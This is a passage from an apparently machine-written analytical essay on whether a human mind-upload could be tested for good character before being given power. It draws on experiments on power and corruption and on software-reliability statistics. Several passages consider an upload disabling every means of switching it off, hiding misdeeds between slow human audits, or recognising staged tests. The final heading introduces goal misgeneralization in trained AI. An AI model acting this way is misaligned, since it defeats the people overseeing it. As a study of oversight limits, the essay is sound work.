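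The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences can't be forecast this way. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul imagines a person who has one chance to become a vampire. All their friends have done it and say they love it. But nobody can know what being a vampire is like until they are one, and becoming one would change what the person cares about. They can't decide in the usual way, by imagining each life and choosing the one they would prefer, because they can't imagine life as a vampire and don't know whether their present or future preferences should count. Paul thinks having a first child is a real choice of the same kind.

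One common reply is that a person can rely on what has happened to others, as when somebody who has never had a child reads about how thousands of parents have fared. Paul doubts that such averages can settle what a particular person should choose. A certifier, though, only has to predict conduct, and predicting what parents do doesn't require knowing what parenthood feels like. Parenthood also hardly changes the Big Five on average, so an experience can be impossible to imagine beforehand and still leave most of a person's traits in place. Paul's argument therefore doesn't show that power would change an upload's character. It does give good reason to distrust what a candidate says on the subject, though a certifier who has never held such power can't imagine it any better than the candidate can.

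### New to the person and new to humanity

A situation can be new to the person in it, as a first winter in Antarctica is, or new to humanity. All the studies above concern the first kind. Millions of girls had reached puberty before Caspi and Moffitt's subjects did, and the selectors for the polar stations could ask about men who had served there before.

Caspi and Moffitt's theory might well apply to the first upload to hold power. If people fall back on their characters because they themselves don't know what to do, it doesn't seem to matter whether somebody else once knew. But selectors still need predecessors to find out whether their tests work. Palinkas and colleagues could discover that conscientiousness was a drawback only because 657 men had already spent the winter in Antarctica. Selectors choosing the first crew would very likely have looked for conscientious men and felt quite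 confident about it.

Early spaceflight is one of the few cases in which people had to certify someone for conditions no human had experienced. Before Yuri Gagarin's flight in 1961, Soviet doctors did not know whether a person could stay sane while weightless. They had tested Gagarin thoroughly on the ground and thought highly of him, but the engineers still locked the spacecraft's manual controls. They put the code in a sealed envelope on board, reasoning that a man who could open it and enter the number was still sane. Gagarin stayed calm throughout the 108-minute flight and never needed the controls.

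## What happens to people who are given power

People have been giving one another power for thousands of years, though never as much as an upload might get. If power tends to affect everyone who holds it in the same way, a certifier could start from that pattern when predicting how an upload would behave.

According to Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic*, many Turks think that Recep Tayyip Erdoğan changed from a man of the people into a tyrant. After accusations of corruption began in 2013, he imprisoned hundreds of police officers, prosecutors, journalists and generals. The nineteenth-century historian Lord Acton, who wrote that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely", would have blamed power itself. But other explanations also fit Erdoğan's career, and a certifier would need different tests depending on which was right.

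### Four explanations for bad rulers

Acton's explanation is that power changes people. A ruler who was honest at first is no longer honest after some years of flattery and obedience. If so, testing people before they gain power helps only if testers know roughly how much it will change them. For example, testers who expected power to lower everyone's honesty by one standard deviation could set the pass mark one standard deviation higher.

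Power might instead reveal what people were already like. A bully who had to be polite to his employers can stop being polite, and a generous person has something to give away. Bad people then behave worse and good people better, so a test could work if it found the traits that people don't show in ordinary life. In the earlier equation for conduct in a new situation, m + b · x + e, power changes people if it lowers m, the average, and reveals them if it raises b, the weight of each person's honesty.

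It is also possible that corruptible people seek power, an objection that *Corruptions of power?* (2023) attributes to Brian Klaas's book *Corruptible*. Perhaps the first Green politicians to disappoint their supporters were the members who had most wanted status. Of the possible explanations, this one would be the most favorable for certification, because the flaw would be present before the person took office. An examiner could reject such people or choose someone who had never applied.

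The last explanation is that power changes only what people can get away with. A ruler weighs gains against penalties as before, but there is more to steal and the police no longer investigate. Candidate B, who is fair only when accountable, would behave this way. Tempting B in secret with a large enough prize would reveal this before B had any power.

When a ruler behaves badly in office, it can be hard to tell whether power changed their character or only gave them better opportunities. Taking the power away should show which it was. A person whom power had changed would probably go on behaving badly for a while, whereas someone who had only been responding to opportunity would behave well as soon as penalties returned. Testers could try this on an upload, but none of the laboratory experiments described below did it with people.

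*How Power Corrupts* adds that corruption takes many forms and that, for any particular person, something other than power could have caused the behaviour, giving Hitler as an example. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need cases in which people get power by luck.

### Giving students power over each other's pay

For *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and made 162 of them leaders by lot. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how to divide money with followers in the same room. By default the leader received 220 points and each follower 190, with 100 points worth $5.60. A leader could give up 10 points so that everyone got 210, or take 50 extra points by reducing the followers' total by 60, which left the group poorer overall.

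The researchers varied power in two ways. Some leaders had one follower and others had three. Some also had a fourth option, to take 150 extra points, which reduced the followers' combined total by 180. The estimated chance that a leader would take extra money was 39 percent with one follower and three options, and 78 percent with three followers and four options.

Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, ran nearly the same experiment at another European university and analysed 149 leaders. Their results differ in an important way:

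| Leader's position | Took extra money, original experiment | Took extra money, later experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 options | 39% | 24% |
| 3 followers, 3 options | 61% | 26% |
| 1 follower, 4 options | 59% | 53% |
| 3 followers, 4 options | 78% | 47% |

The extra option made leaders more selfish in both experiments, but extra followers did so only in the first. The extra option also tripled the most a leader could gain by being selfish, and no leader faced a penalty. The simplest explanation for the option's effect is that more people act selfishly when they can gain more, which doesn't require power to have changed them.

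Having more followers is closer to what most people mean by power, but it also spread the harm more thinly. The leader's gain from the 50-point option stayed the same, while the loss was split among three people, so each lost 20 points instead of 60. A leader might have felt that this hurt nobody very much. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that officials who steal from taxpayers are in the same position, since each citizen loses very little.

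Giurge and colleagues did find one sign that power over others changes how people think. After learning their role but before dividing the money, the leaders read three moral dilemmas and ranked the considerations that mattered most to them. The dilemmas were unrelated to the followers or the money, such as whether a doctor should give an overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain. The test measures how much weight someone gives principles like justice and the common good, compared with personal advantage or other people's approval. Leaders with three followers scored 6.6 points lower than leaders with one, on a scale where the average was 39 and the standard deviation 13.5.

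A drop of half a standard deviation is large for a role the students had held for a few minutes. However, the leaders with three followers also tended to sit in larger groups, which might have affected them. And although their reasoning was less principled, they didn't take extra money noticeably more often.

### Breaking a rule they had endorsed

In their second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues first asked all the students what a responsible leader should choose. About 81 percent named the default, 16 percent the more generous option and 3 percent the selfish one. The researchers announced the result, so every leader knew what the others expected. Each of the 168 leaders then made 15 decisions in three stages of five.

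All the leaders began with one follower and three options. A lottery picked 72 of them to gain power. These leaders got two more followers in the second stage and a very selfish option in the third. That option gave the leader 250 points instead of the default 100 and left each follower with 10 instead of 70. The other 96 leaders kept one follower and the original three options.

Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option in the poll, 46.8 percent of those with low power never took extra money in the last two stages, compared with 19.4 percent of those with high power. Among all leaders who gained power, the estimated chance of being selfish in every round of a stage rose from 20 percent to 25 and then to 39. It stayed at about 14 percent for leaders who did not gain power.

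Part of the gap between 46.8 and 19.4 percent was probably there from the start. The leaders due to gain power were already a little more selfish in the first stage, when everyone had the same power (correlation 0.17). But power still had a strong effect on how fast selfishness grew after the researchers allowed for each leader's starting point, so chance differences between the groups don't fully explain the result. The clearest jump in selfishness came in the third stage, when the prize was also larger.

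A certifier who had only polled the students would have been badly misled, as Milgram would have been if he had relied on people's predictions of their own behavior. Most of these students knew and said what a responsible leader should do, but then acted differently to gain a few dollars.

### Whether good character protects people

The students had answered a HEXACO questionnaire several weeks earlier, so Bendahan and colleagues could test whether honesty-humility protected them. More honest leaders started out less selfish, but honesty did not significantly weaken the effect of gaining power. The researchers conclude that it "did not shield leaders" from corruption. On this reading, an examiner who picked the most honest candidate would get someone who started out less selfish but whose selfishness grew just as much with power.

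The study of 168 leaders didn't find that honesty changes power's effect, but it may still do so. For a leader with average testosterone, gaining power added about 1.36 to the growth in selfish decisions, on the model's scale. Each extra standard deviation of honesty changed this effect by an estimated +0.15, with a 95 percent range from roughly −0.4 to +0.7. At the lower end, each standard deviation of honesty would remove nearly a third of power's effect. If that held for extreme scorers, about four fifths of the effect would disappear for the average member of the most honest 1 percent, who scores 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. At the upper end, power would make honest people more selfish than it makes others. A certifier therefore can't tell from this experiment whether selecting for honesty would nearly solve the problem or make it worse.

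*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) supports the case for certification. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people were less likely to act in their own interest when they felt powerful if being a moral person was central to how they saw themselves, and more likely to if it wasn't. Feeling powerful seemed to make people with this strong moral identity more alert to the moral side of a decision, and the others less alert. An earlier study by Serena Chen and colleagues similarly found that people who naturally attend to others' needs became more concerned for others when they had power.

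These findings support the view that power reveals the character people already have. They would also give an examiner a trait to look for. But the study by DeCelles and colleagues is about feeling powerful, which may differ from controlling somebody's pay. A candidate who wanted a post could also easily claim a strong moral identity. The two studies measured different traits and different kinds of power, so they could both be right.

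Testosterone made more difference than honesty in the Swiss experiment. Power affected leaders whose testosterone was one standard deviation above average more than twice as much as those one standard deviation below. Mead, Baumeister and colleagues (2018), in *Power Increases the Socially Toxic Component of Narcissism*, told some participants that they would be the boss in a group task and others that everyone would share control. The future bosses were more willing to do things like take credit for a subordinate's idea, but only if they had high testosterone. The evidence that testosterone affected how entitled the bosses felt was weaker. The group task never took place, so nobody had a chance to misuse their power.

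An upload has no glands, so its engineers would have to simulate hormones or leave out their effects. Either choice might change how power affected it. They could run the same mind at several hormone settings and compare how it behaved.

### Feeling powerful

The most influential theory of what power does to people is approach-inhibition theory, which Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed in 2003. It holds that powerful people pay attention to rewards, feel good, make quick judgements and act on their impulses, because they have plenty of resources and few people can punish them. People without power watch for threats, feel worse, think more carefully and hold back. For example, a manager who has a thought in a meeting interrupts, while a new employee with the same thought waits to see how the manager is reacting.

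*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) tested this theory by combining 1,712 results from 269,534 participants, and the theory held up well. Power was linked to more attention to rewards, better mood and less inhibited behaviour, and more weakly to reduced caution. Most of power's effect on behaviour seemed to come from its effect on people's feelings.

People who act on impulse can act well or badly. A disinhibited manager might insult a colleague or give one an unplanned day off. The theory therefore fits best with the idea that power reveals what people are already like. But if nearly everyone has selfish impulses they normally hold back, power could also worsen average conduct, making it look as though power had changed people.

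*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 14,871 people on whether a temporary feeling of power changes how likely people are to help, donate or cooperate. On average it made no difference, but individual studies found strong effects in both directions.

Some of that variation depended on whether anyone was watching. When others could see participants' behavior, those who felt powerful behaved better than those who didn't, by 0.75 standard deviations. When nobody could see, they behaved worse by 0.37 standard deviations, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference between the two settings was highly statistically significant. PsyPost's *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta-analysis* reports a weaker version of the same pattern for social class, which had a correlation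 with generosity of 0.065 in public and 0.016 in private.

If this is right, testers who watched a newly powerful candidate would see unusually good conduct and draw the wrong conclusion from it. But the evidence is thin. Only ten results concern visible acts, and four of those seem to come from two experiments. Zhu and colleagues apparently entered each experiment twice, once from a thesis and once from the published article, since the group sizes and shares of women are identical. Their table also lists several negative results with entirely positive confidence intervals, so at least some of its entries are wrong.

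Some recent evidence on hidden motives is less gloomy. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) examined only kinds of helping that could not improve the helper's standing, and found that power encouraged such help more than status did.

A wider problem is that most psychologists who try to make participants feel powerful don't give them any power. They often use priming, in which participants write about a time when they had power over someone, or someone had power over them, and then do an apparently unrelated task. *Rival or comrade?* (Feenstra, Oedzes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 339 studies of how power affects people's treatment of others. Researchers had manipulated power in 82.3 percent of the studies, for instance by priming or by assigning a role, and had measured the power that participants actually had in only 16.5 percent.

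Participants who have just written about being in charge can often guess what the researchers want to know, and may behave as they think powerful people should. Remembering power also might not feel much like having it. In a well-known experiment, priming people with power made them worse at seeing another person's point of view. About twenty university laboratories repeated the experiment in a joint project published in 2016 and found no effect.

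Zhu and colleagues compared priming studies with experiments that put people in more or less powerful positions, and neither kind showed a significant average effect on helping. Better methods therefore wouldn't necessarily have changed the conclusion. But a certifier should be slow to rely on any single finding from the priming studies, including the encouraging ones.

The same literature has almost nothing on how powerful people treat each other, which would matter if several uploads held power at once. Feenstra and colleagues found only four studies in which both sides were powerful. In one, powerful people who had to work together fought more over status and shared less information than other groups.

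### Who ends up in office

A lottery decided who led in the Swiss experiment, but people normally have to want power and then persuade others to give it to them. These two steps could favour different kinds of people.

Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang asked college students in Bangalore to roll a die in private and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. Students who reported suspiciously high totals were more likely to want a government job. In a similar test in Denmark, researchers found that the more honest students were more likely to want one. Corruptible people may therefore seek office mainly where it is a good way to get rich.

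*Avoiding the Perils of Power* (Dorf, 2016) describes evidence Keltner gathered in *The Power Paradox* that, in many settings, decent people who care about others are more likely to gain power than megalomaniacs are. Dorf finds this plausible for well-functioning societies, where people would rather give power to somebody who will use it for the common good, though exceptions are easy to think of.

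If decent people often gain power and powerful people often behave badly, then at least some decent people must start behaving badly in office. That would be a worse problem for certification than having many dishonest applicants, because it would arise even when selection had gone fairly well.

Political scientists study the effect of holding office by comparing candidates who barely won an election with candidates who barely lost, since the two groups were probably similar beforehand. Andrew Eggers and Jens Hainmueller compared such candidates for the British parliament after the Second World War. Conservatives who narrowly won died almost twice as rich as Conservatives who narrowly lost, but Labour winners were no richer than Labour losers. The Conservatives seem to have earned the money largely from legal outside jobs, such as company directorships, so office probably affected them by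 changing what people offered them.

Researchers in Zambia came closer to measuring character. They invited politicians who had narrowly won or lost an earlier election to play games for money that showed how far they returned favours. Those who had held office returned favours more. Since the games were not part of anybody's job, this is evidence that holding office also changes how people behave outside it. It is harder to say whether the change was for the better, because returning favours helps politicians keep their bargains but is also how a businessman gets a contract in exchange for a bribe.

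The best evidence on whether facing re-election restrains officials comes from Brazil, where mayors can serve only two terms in a row and so don't have to worry about the next election during their second. In 2003 the federal government began choosing towns by lottery and auditing their accounts. Economists who studied the audits found that mayors who could run again had misused 27 percent less money than those who couldn't.

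Second-term mayors also differ from first-term mayors in having won twice and having had more time to learn how to steal. The economists tried to allow for this, for example by comparing them with first-term mayors who later won re-election, and the difference in corruption remained. Both groups held the same post with much the same powers, so the difference looks much more like a response to what they stood to lose than like power gradually corrupting them. A town that judged its mayor's honesty by the first term would have underestimated the corruption in the second.

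Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, since the state of the economy is unlikely to cause such deaths. Economic growth changed noticeably after the deaths of autocrats but not after the deaths of democratic leaders. Differences between rulers therefore seem to matter more when fewer people can stop the ruler, as we would expect if power reveals character. This is some reason to choose rulers carefully. But growth rates are a poor measure of honesty, and the study doesn't show that a test could have picked out the better autocrats in advance.

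### Tendencies that only power would trigger

A more troubling possibility is that evolution gave people tendencies that stay inactive until they gain power. *Why Does Power Corrupt?*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), argues for this using the example of an ancestral tribe. A chief who took several wives and gave his children more of the meat would leave more descendants than a chief who didn't. But nobody becomes chief by promising to do that. An ambitious man could lie about his plans, but people lie imperfectly and their rivals are good at noticing.

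Evolution could solve this problem by making him sincere. The young man believes that the old chief is corrupt and that the tribe would be better off with a new one. He wins support because he means it. Once he is in charge, other desires become stronger, and he finds reasons why he deserves what the old chief had, even if he never planned to.

Such a person is a version of candidate C, who is honest even in secret until he commands an army. Questionnaires, reports from old friends and secret temptations would all correctly identify his present motives. Even an inspector who could read every belief in his uploaded brain would find that he meant what he said. To predict the change, the inspector would have to find a mechanism that wasn't operating yet and work out what would trigger it. An accurate emulation would include this mechanism whether or not the engineers knew about it.

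Yudkowsky thinks that people can overcome these tendencies, and the hypothesis has several critics. Some object that it doesn't explain rulers like Hitler and Stalin, who could have used their almost unlimited power to indulge themselves but mostly used it to get more power and to hurt people they thought of as enemies. A defender could reply that no ancestor ever ruled more than a few thousand people, so evolution would not have prepared a human mind for ruling a hundred million. That might rescue the hypothesis, but it would then give no clear prediction for an upload.

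Another objection is that a brain can't detect power directly, the way it detects sugar. A tendency that switched on with power would have to respond to signs of it, such as other people's deference or the absence of anyone willing to object. If so, testers could surround an upload with obedient simulated people and see whether its desires changed. The test might not require millions of them.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggests flattery as a rival mechanism, which requires no special tendency. Rulers have bad ideas like everyone else, but the people around them say the ideas are good. A ruler could keep good values and still do terrible things because nobody told him the facts. The reader thinks flattery could lead a ruler in almost any direction, whereas evolved tendencies should produce the same few vices, such as having many sexual partners. An official opposition would help against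 both mechanisms. A character test given before a candidate takes power would not detect the problem with flattery, because the candidate still has friends who disagree with him.

The laboratory evidence doesn't settle whether people evolved to exploit power. In the Swiss experiment, students with more power exploited others more, as this hypothesis predicts. But they would also have done so if power merely gave them a larger prize or made each victim's loss smaller. A better test would check whether people develop new desires after gaining power, in areas where exploiting it would have helped their ancestors reproduce.

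### Three followers and less than $100

The effects of power may depend on how much of it a person has. In the strongest experiments described here, each leader had power over only three anonymous people. Leaders in the first Swiss experiment made one decision, in a session of about 15 minutes. Leaders in the second made 15 decisions, and the most any of them earned was $98.06.

Extrapolating from such small amounts of power can give almost any answer. Increasing the number of followers from one to three raised the share of selfish leaders from 39 to 61 percent in the original experiment, and from 24 to 26 percent when Giurge and colleagues repeated it. Going from three followers to a country of 300 million means tripling the number nearly seventeen more times. If each tripling had the effect estimated by the original experiment's statistical model, practically every ruler would make the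 selfish choice every time. If the effect levelled off at three followers, rulers would choose selfishly no more often than the business students who had three followers. The data fit both possibilities equally well because they cover only leaders with one or three followers.

Real officials hold more power than participants in experiments, but a Brazilian mayor still answers to judges and federal auditors, and a member of parliament has only one vote among hundreds. Dictators have come closest to the power that an upload might hold. Stalin ruled more than 150 million people for over two decades, but nobody tested his character beforehand, and he was not chosen at random.

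## What speed and copying do to a record of good conduct

Even if power left an upload's character unchanged, the upload might still do something terrible, because it would act far more often than any person has. A surgeon with a one in 10,000 chance of a fatal slip per operation has a better than even chance of performing 5,000 operations without killing anyone. Over a million operations, the same surgeon would kill about a hundred patients.

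Write p for the chance that a mind gives in to a serious temptation on one occasion. It gets through that occasion with probability 1 − p, and through N independent occasions with probability (1 − p)^N, so

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a system has a one in 1,000 chance of failing on each occasion, independently of the others, its chance of failing at least once is about 1 percent over ten occasions, 63 percent over a thousand and more than 99.99 percent over ten thousand.

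### Thirty years without a lapse

Testers don't know p. They only have a record, and the best record a candidate can have is n temptations with no failures. To see what this rules out, they can ask how large p could be before such a clean record had less than a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting series of operations with no deaths. It works well when n is above 30.

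Suppose a candidate has faced one serious temptation a week for thirty years, about 1,500 in all, and resisted every one. Few people could match that, and it puts a 95 percent upper bound on p of 3/1,500, or 0.2 percent. If uploads of this candidate also met one serious temptation in every week they experienced, the same bound would allow the following:

| | Temptations a year | Failures a year at the upper bound |
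|---|---|---|
| The original person | 50 | 0.1 |
| One upload at 1,000 times human speed | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 copies at 1,000 times human speed | 50 million | 100,000 |

Testers would need 300 million clean trials to bring the bound down to one in 100 million, which would take nearly six million years at one trial a week. Even then, the thousand copies could have a 39 percent chance of at least one failure in their first year.

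A defender of certification can object that an upper bound isn't an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, a substance radiologists give patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three puts the risk at no more than 1.8 percent. But the old agent caused serious reactions in only 0.15 percent of patients. Starting from that figure, Winkler and colleagues estimate the new agent's risk at 0.022 percent, about eighty times below the bound. An honest candidate's true failure rate may likewise be far below 0.2 percent. However, the estimate for the new agent relied on long experience with the old one, and nobody has experience with uploads in power.

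### Proving that failures are very rare

Engineers who build aircraft computers have the same problem. A common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, and it needs to be that strict because fleets are large. According to *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), a thousand aircraft that only just met this standard would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over thirty years.

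They worked out how much testing it would take to show that software was this reliable. If testers begin with no opinion about the failure rate, and the software then runs for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Software that has run for a thousand hours without a failure therefore has even odds of running another thousand without one. Testers would need to watch it run without a failure for a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years, to have even odds of a billion more. Less testing would be enough only if they already had strong reasons to think the software was reliable, and most of their confidence would then come from those reasons.

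By this formula, a person with thirty clean years has a 50% chance of thirty more. A thousand uploaded copies of that person, running at a thousand times human speed, would together accumulate another thirty years of experience in about 16 minutes, and their chance of a clean first year would be about one in 33,000. Adding the copies gradually would make the first failure more likely to happen while the uploads were still few and slow, but it would not improve the odds of reaching the same total experience without a failure.

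Butler and Finelli came to a similar conclusion at NASA the same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a computer has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, to see one failure. Running 10,000 computers at once would cut the wait to 114 years.

Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A character flaw that rare would stay hidden through nearly every human life, but the thousand fast copies would reveal it within two days on average. If engineers removed the flaw by editing the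 upload, they might introduce another, and they would need a long run without failures to be confident they hadn't.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that works slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If software handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take only about 16 days. An upload might qualify, since serious temptations may come once a week but a staged one might last only an hour. A thousand copies running at a thousand times human speed could complete 300 million of these trials in under two weeks. The first uploads would be much slower and more expensive. At the 2026 memo's figures of $40,000 an hour and five times human speed, the same trials would cost about $2.4 trillion. Testers would also have to judge the results, which Butler and Finelli warn can take longer than running the tests, and the upload would have to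 believe that all 300 million temptations were real.

Testers might instead forecast the failures they have no time to observe. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test question is to produce a bad answer from a language model, then measures how the risk from the worst questions grows as the set gets larger. From 900 questions, its forecasts for 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 percent of the misuse cases. Testers could apply this method to an upload by using saved states to repeat each temptation until they knew how often the upload gave in. But those forecasts were for a set 100 times larger than the one tested, and 50 million temptations is more than 30,000 times as many as 1,500.

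Over a long enough period, whether a mind ever misbehaves depends on whether it has any flaw at all. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, prove a similar result for software that has passed all its tests. As the number of future uses grows, the most cautious estimate of its chance of never failing falls to the probability that it has no faults. Suppose testers think a candidate is equally likely to be flawless or to fail once in 10,000 temptations. Thirty clean years would raise the probability that it is flawless only from 50 to 54 percent, because a flawed candidate would probably have a clean record too. If the candidate then faced 50 million temptations in a year, a flawed one would almost certainly fail, so the chance of a clean year would also be 54 percent.

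### When the post brings different temptations

These calculations assume that the temptations of power come in the same proportions as those in the record. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) shows that if they don't, the bound can rise by a factor of up to the largest ratio of a situation's share in use to its share in the tests. That ratio is the largest of the weights w(x) that testers used earlier to adjust results for a new post.

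In their example, a safety system passes 3,000 tests covering five kinds of emergency, but only six of the tests cover the rarest kind. The 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1 percent. If the rarest kind makes up 10.2 percent of emergencies instead of 0.2 percent, the bound rises to 4 percent. Six passes are very little evidence, since a system that failed 39 percent of the time in that kind of emergency would still have a 5 percent chance of passing all six tests. Adding 300 tests of the rarest kind lowers the bound to 0.22 percent.

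Perhaps only three of the candidate's 1,500 temptations came when nobody could ever have found out, but half of a ruler's temptations are like that. A candidate who resisted all three could still give in to as many as 63 percent of such temptations, so the upper bound on the overall failure rate in office would be about 32 percent instead of 0.2 percent. A tester going through somebody's life might not know which three temptations those were, unlike an accountant checking a safety system's log.

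### Failures that come in clusters

The rule of three also assumes that failures are independent, and people's failures often aren't. An official who pads one expense claim and gets away with it is more likely to pad the next. Someone who behaves well for decades may steal repeatedly during one bad year of debt.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with one extra quantity, λ, the chance that a failure is followed immediately by another. The chance of a clean record is then

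(1 − p) · (1 − (1 − λ)p / (1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹.

A candidate who fails 0.2 percent of the time has only a 5 percent chance of getting through 1,500 temptations cleanly if failures are independent. If λ is 0.9, so that failures come in runs of about ten, the chance is 74 percent. A clean record therefore does much less to rule out a candidate who rarely fails but keeps failing once they start. If λ is 1, the chance of a clean record is 1 − p however long testing lasts, so clean trials after the first add no evidence.

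Salako and Zhao also found that a very long clean record can make a cautious assessor less confident. Their assessor gives some weight, such as 5 percent, to the possibility that failures cluster. As clean tests accumulate, a merely low failure rate becomes a less plausible explanation, and the assessor increasingly suspects that the tests were too easy, that the checker missed failures, or that something else was wrong with the testing. If an upload had passed a million staged temptations, an assessor would wonder whether it had recognised them as staged. Early results suggest that this effect is much weaker if the assessor also allows some chance that the system has no faults.

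Testers could make an upload's trials nearly independent by restoring its saved state before each one. But an upload that ruled would not be restored after every decision, so a lapse would affect later decisions. Testers would also need to let some copies keep running after a lapse to see whether they recovered.

### A thousand copies of one mind

Copies of one mind share its weaknesses, which changes how failures are distributed but not how many to expect. Suppose a thousand officials face the same temptation at once, and each has a 0.2 percent chance of giving in. If they decide independently, there is an 86 percent chance that at least one gives in, but almost no chance that more than ten do. If they are copies that always decide alike, there is a 99.8 percent chance that none gives in and a 0.2 percent chance that all of them do. In an office that issues building permits, the copies might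 well be preferable. In an army ordered to fire on a crowd, they would be much more dangerous, because a large massacre needs many soldiers to obey.

Engineers often protect a system by running three computers and taking a majority vote. If each computer fails independently with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability about 3p², which is 0.0012 percent when p is 0.2 percent. Three identical copies that always fail together would leave the risk at 0.2 percent.

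Using three different minds would help, though probably less than the formula suggests. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers separately write 27 versions of one program, then ran each version on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one version fails, the others are likely to fail too. Vast power could similarly be hard for people in general to handle, in which case different minds could fail together.

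AI researchers have measured the same effect in language models. If every pair of N forecasters has errors that correlate at ρ, the group is worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), agents running on the same model had a correlation of 0.68, so ten of them were worth about 1.4. At that correlation, a thousand would be worth only 1.5. Ten agents running on different models were worth about 2.2. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models share mistakes too, especially if they are large or come from the same company.

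Copies would become less alike as they had different experiences, but they would also become less like the mind the testers examined. Replacing them often with fresh copies, as Shulman proposes, would limit this drift, but it would also keep their weaknesses identical and would not reduce the number of temptations they met.

### Final failures and second thoughts

Most of the 100,000 possible failures a year might be small. A civil service that behaved well 99.8 percent of the time would be excellent by human standards, and courts could correct many of its failures. A single failure matters far more if nobody can reverse it, such as an upload disabling every means of switching it off.

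Even if only one temptation in a million offered a chance like that, the thousand copies would meet about 50 a year. With a 0.2 percent chance of giving in each time, they would have about a 10 percent chance of an irreversible failure in the first year and 63 percent within ten years. If the chance of giving in were one in 10,000, the ten-year risk would be about 5 percent. One in 10,000 is the lowest failure rate that British nuclear guidelines, as Littlewood and Strigini describe them, let anyone assume for safety-critical software. A human record would probably contain no temptations of this kind, so the testers could not be sure the chance of giving in was even as low as 0.2 percent.

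The best reply is that speed would also give an upload more time to think. At a thousand times human speed, it could think for nearly 17 hours about a question that a visitor expected it to answer within a minute. That should prevent many failures due to haste or temper. The figure of 50 million temptations a year also assumes that they arrive in proportion to the upload's own experience, but many would come from the outside world at human pace, such as a businessman's bribe. If they all came at that pace, the thousand copies would face about 50,000 a year, and the record would allow 100 failures instead of 100,000.

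More time is less helpful to someone who wants the wrong thing, because they can use it to find an excuse. It can also turn one temptation into many. If somebody leaves a treasury unguarded for six hours, a human official has to resist stealing for those six hours, while the fast upload has to resist for what it experiences as about 250 days.

### Sixty-three years in twenty-three days

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls an upload that runs at a thousand times human speed a "kilo-em". The study of Scottish schoolchildren found hardly any relation between ratings of character made 63 years apart, and a kilo-em would live through 63 years in 23 days. Adults change more slowly than children, but if a trait's correlation with its earlier level were 0.96 after one year and fell by the same proportion each year, it would drop below a half in 17 years, which the upload would live through in about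 six days. After one calendar year in office, the upload would have a thousand years of experience, and nobody has observed a mind that old.

Drift might make a mind more rigid instead of changing its values. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, faster uploads would age mentally faster, and some would eventually become too inflexible to earn enough to support themselves. An upload that began at the mental age of 30 would reach 70 in about two weeks. A rigid ruler might keep every principle it had when it was tested, yet fail to notice that circumstances had changed.

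Such an upload would also be cut off from ordinary people. An hour's meeting with a human adviser would take up nearly six weeks of its life, and it would wait almost three hours for each ten-second answer. Even another upload could be too far away for easy conversation, since a signal from London to New York and back takes at least 37 milliseconds, which would feel like 37 seconds. The upload would probably spend most of its time with equally fast minds nearby, many of which might be its own copies. Copies could encourage each other to care about other people, as families and communities do, but if they had all drifted the same way, probably none would object.

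People outside would have little time to notice trouble. A month-long audit would last 82 years for the upload, and a three-day weekend would give it eight years to hide what it had done or make itself harder to remove. *The Age of Em* expects that uploads could afford to archive a copy at least every five minutes of their own time. Engineers could then, in principle, restore a copy from before the trouble began, but only if they knew about the trouble and still had the power to act. Unless the upload's speed were limited, even daily inspections would be almost three years apart in its own time.

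## Goal misgeneralization in trained AI systems and in people

A thousand years of experience might change an upload's character, but a mind can also fail without changing. AI researchers have trained systems that did well throughout training and then pursued goals their makers had not intended, even though their program and skill were the same as before. The researchers could retrain such a system with one detail changed to see whether the failure went away, but nobody can do this with a corrupt minister.

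### Competent at the wrong thing

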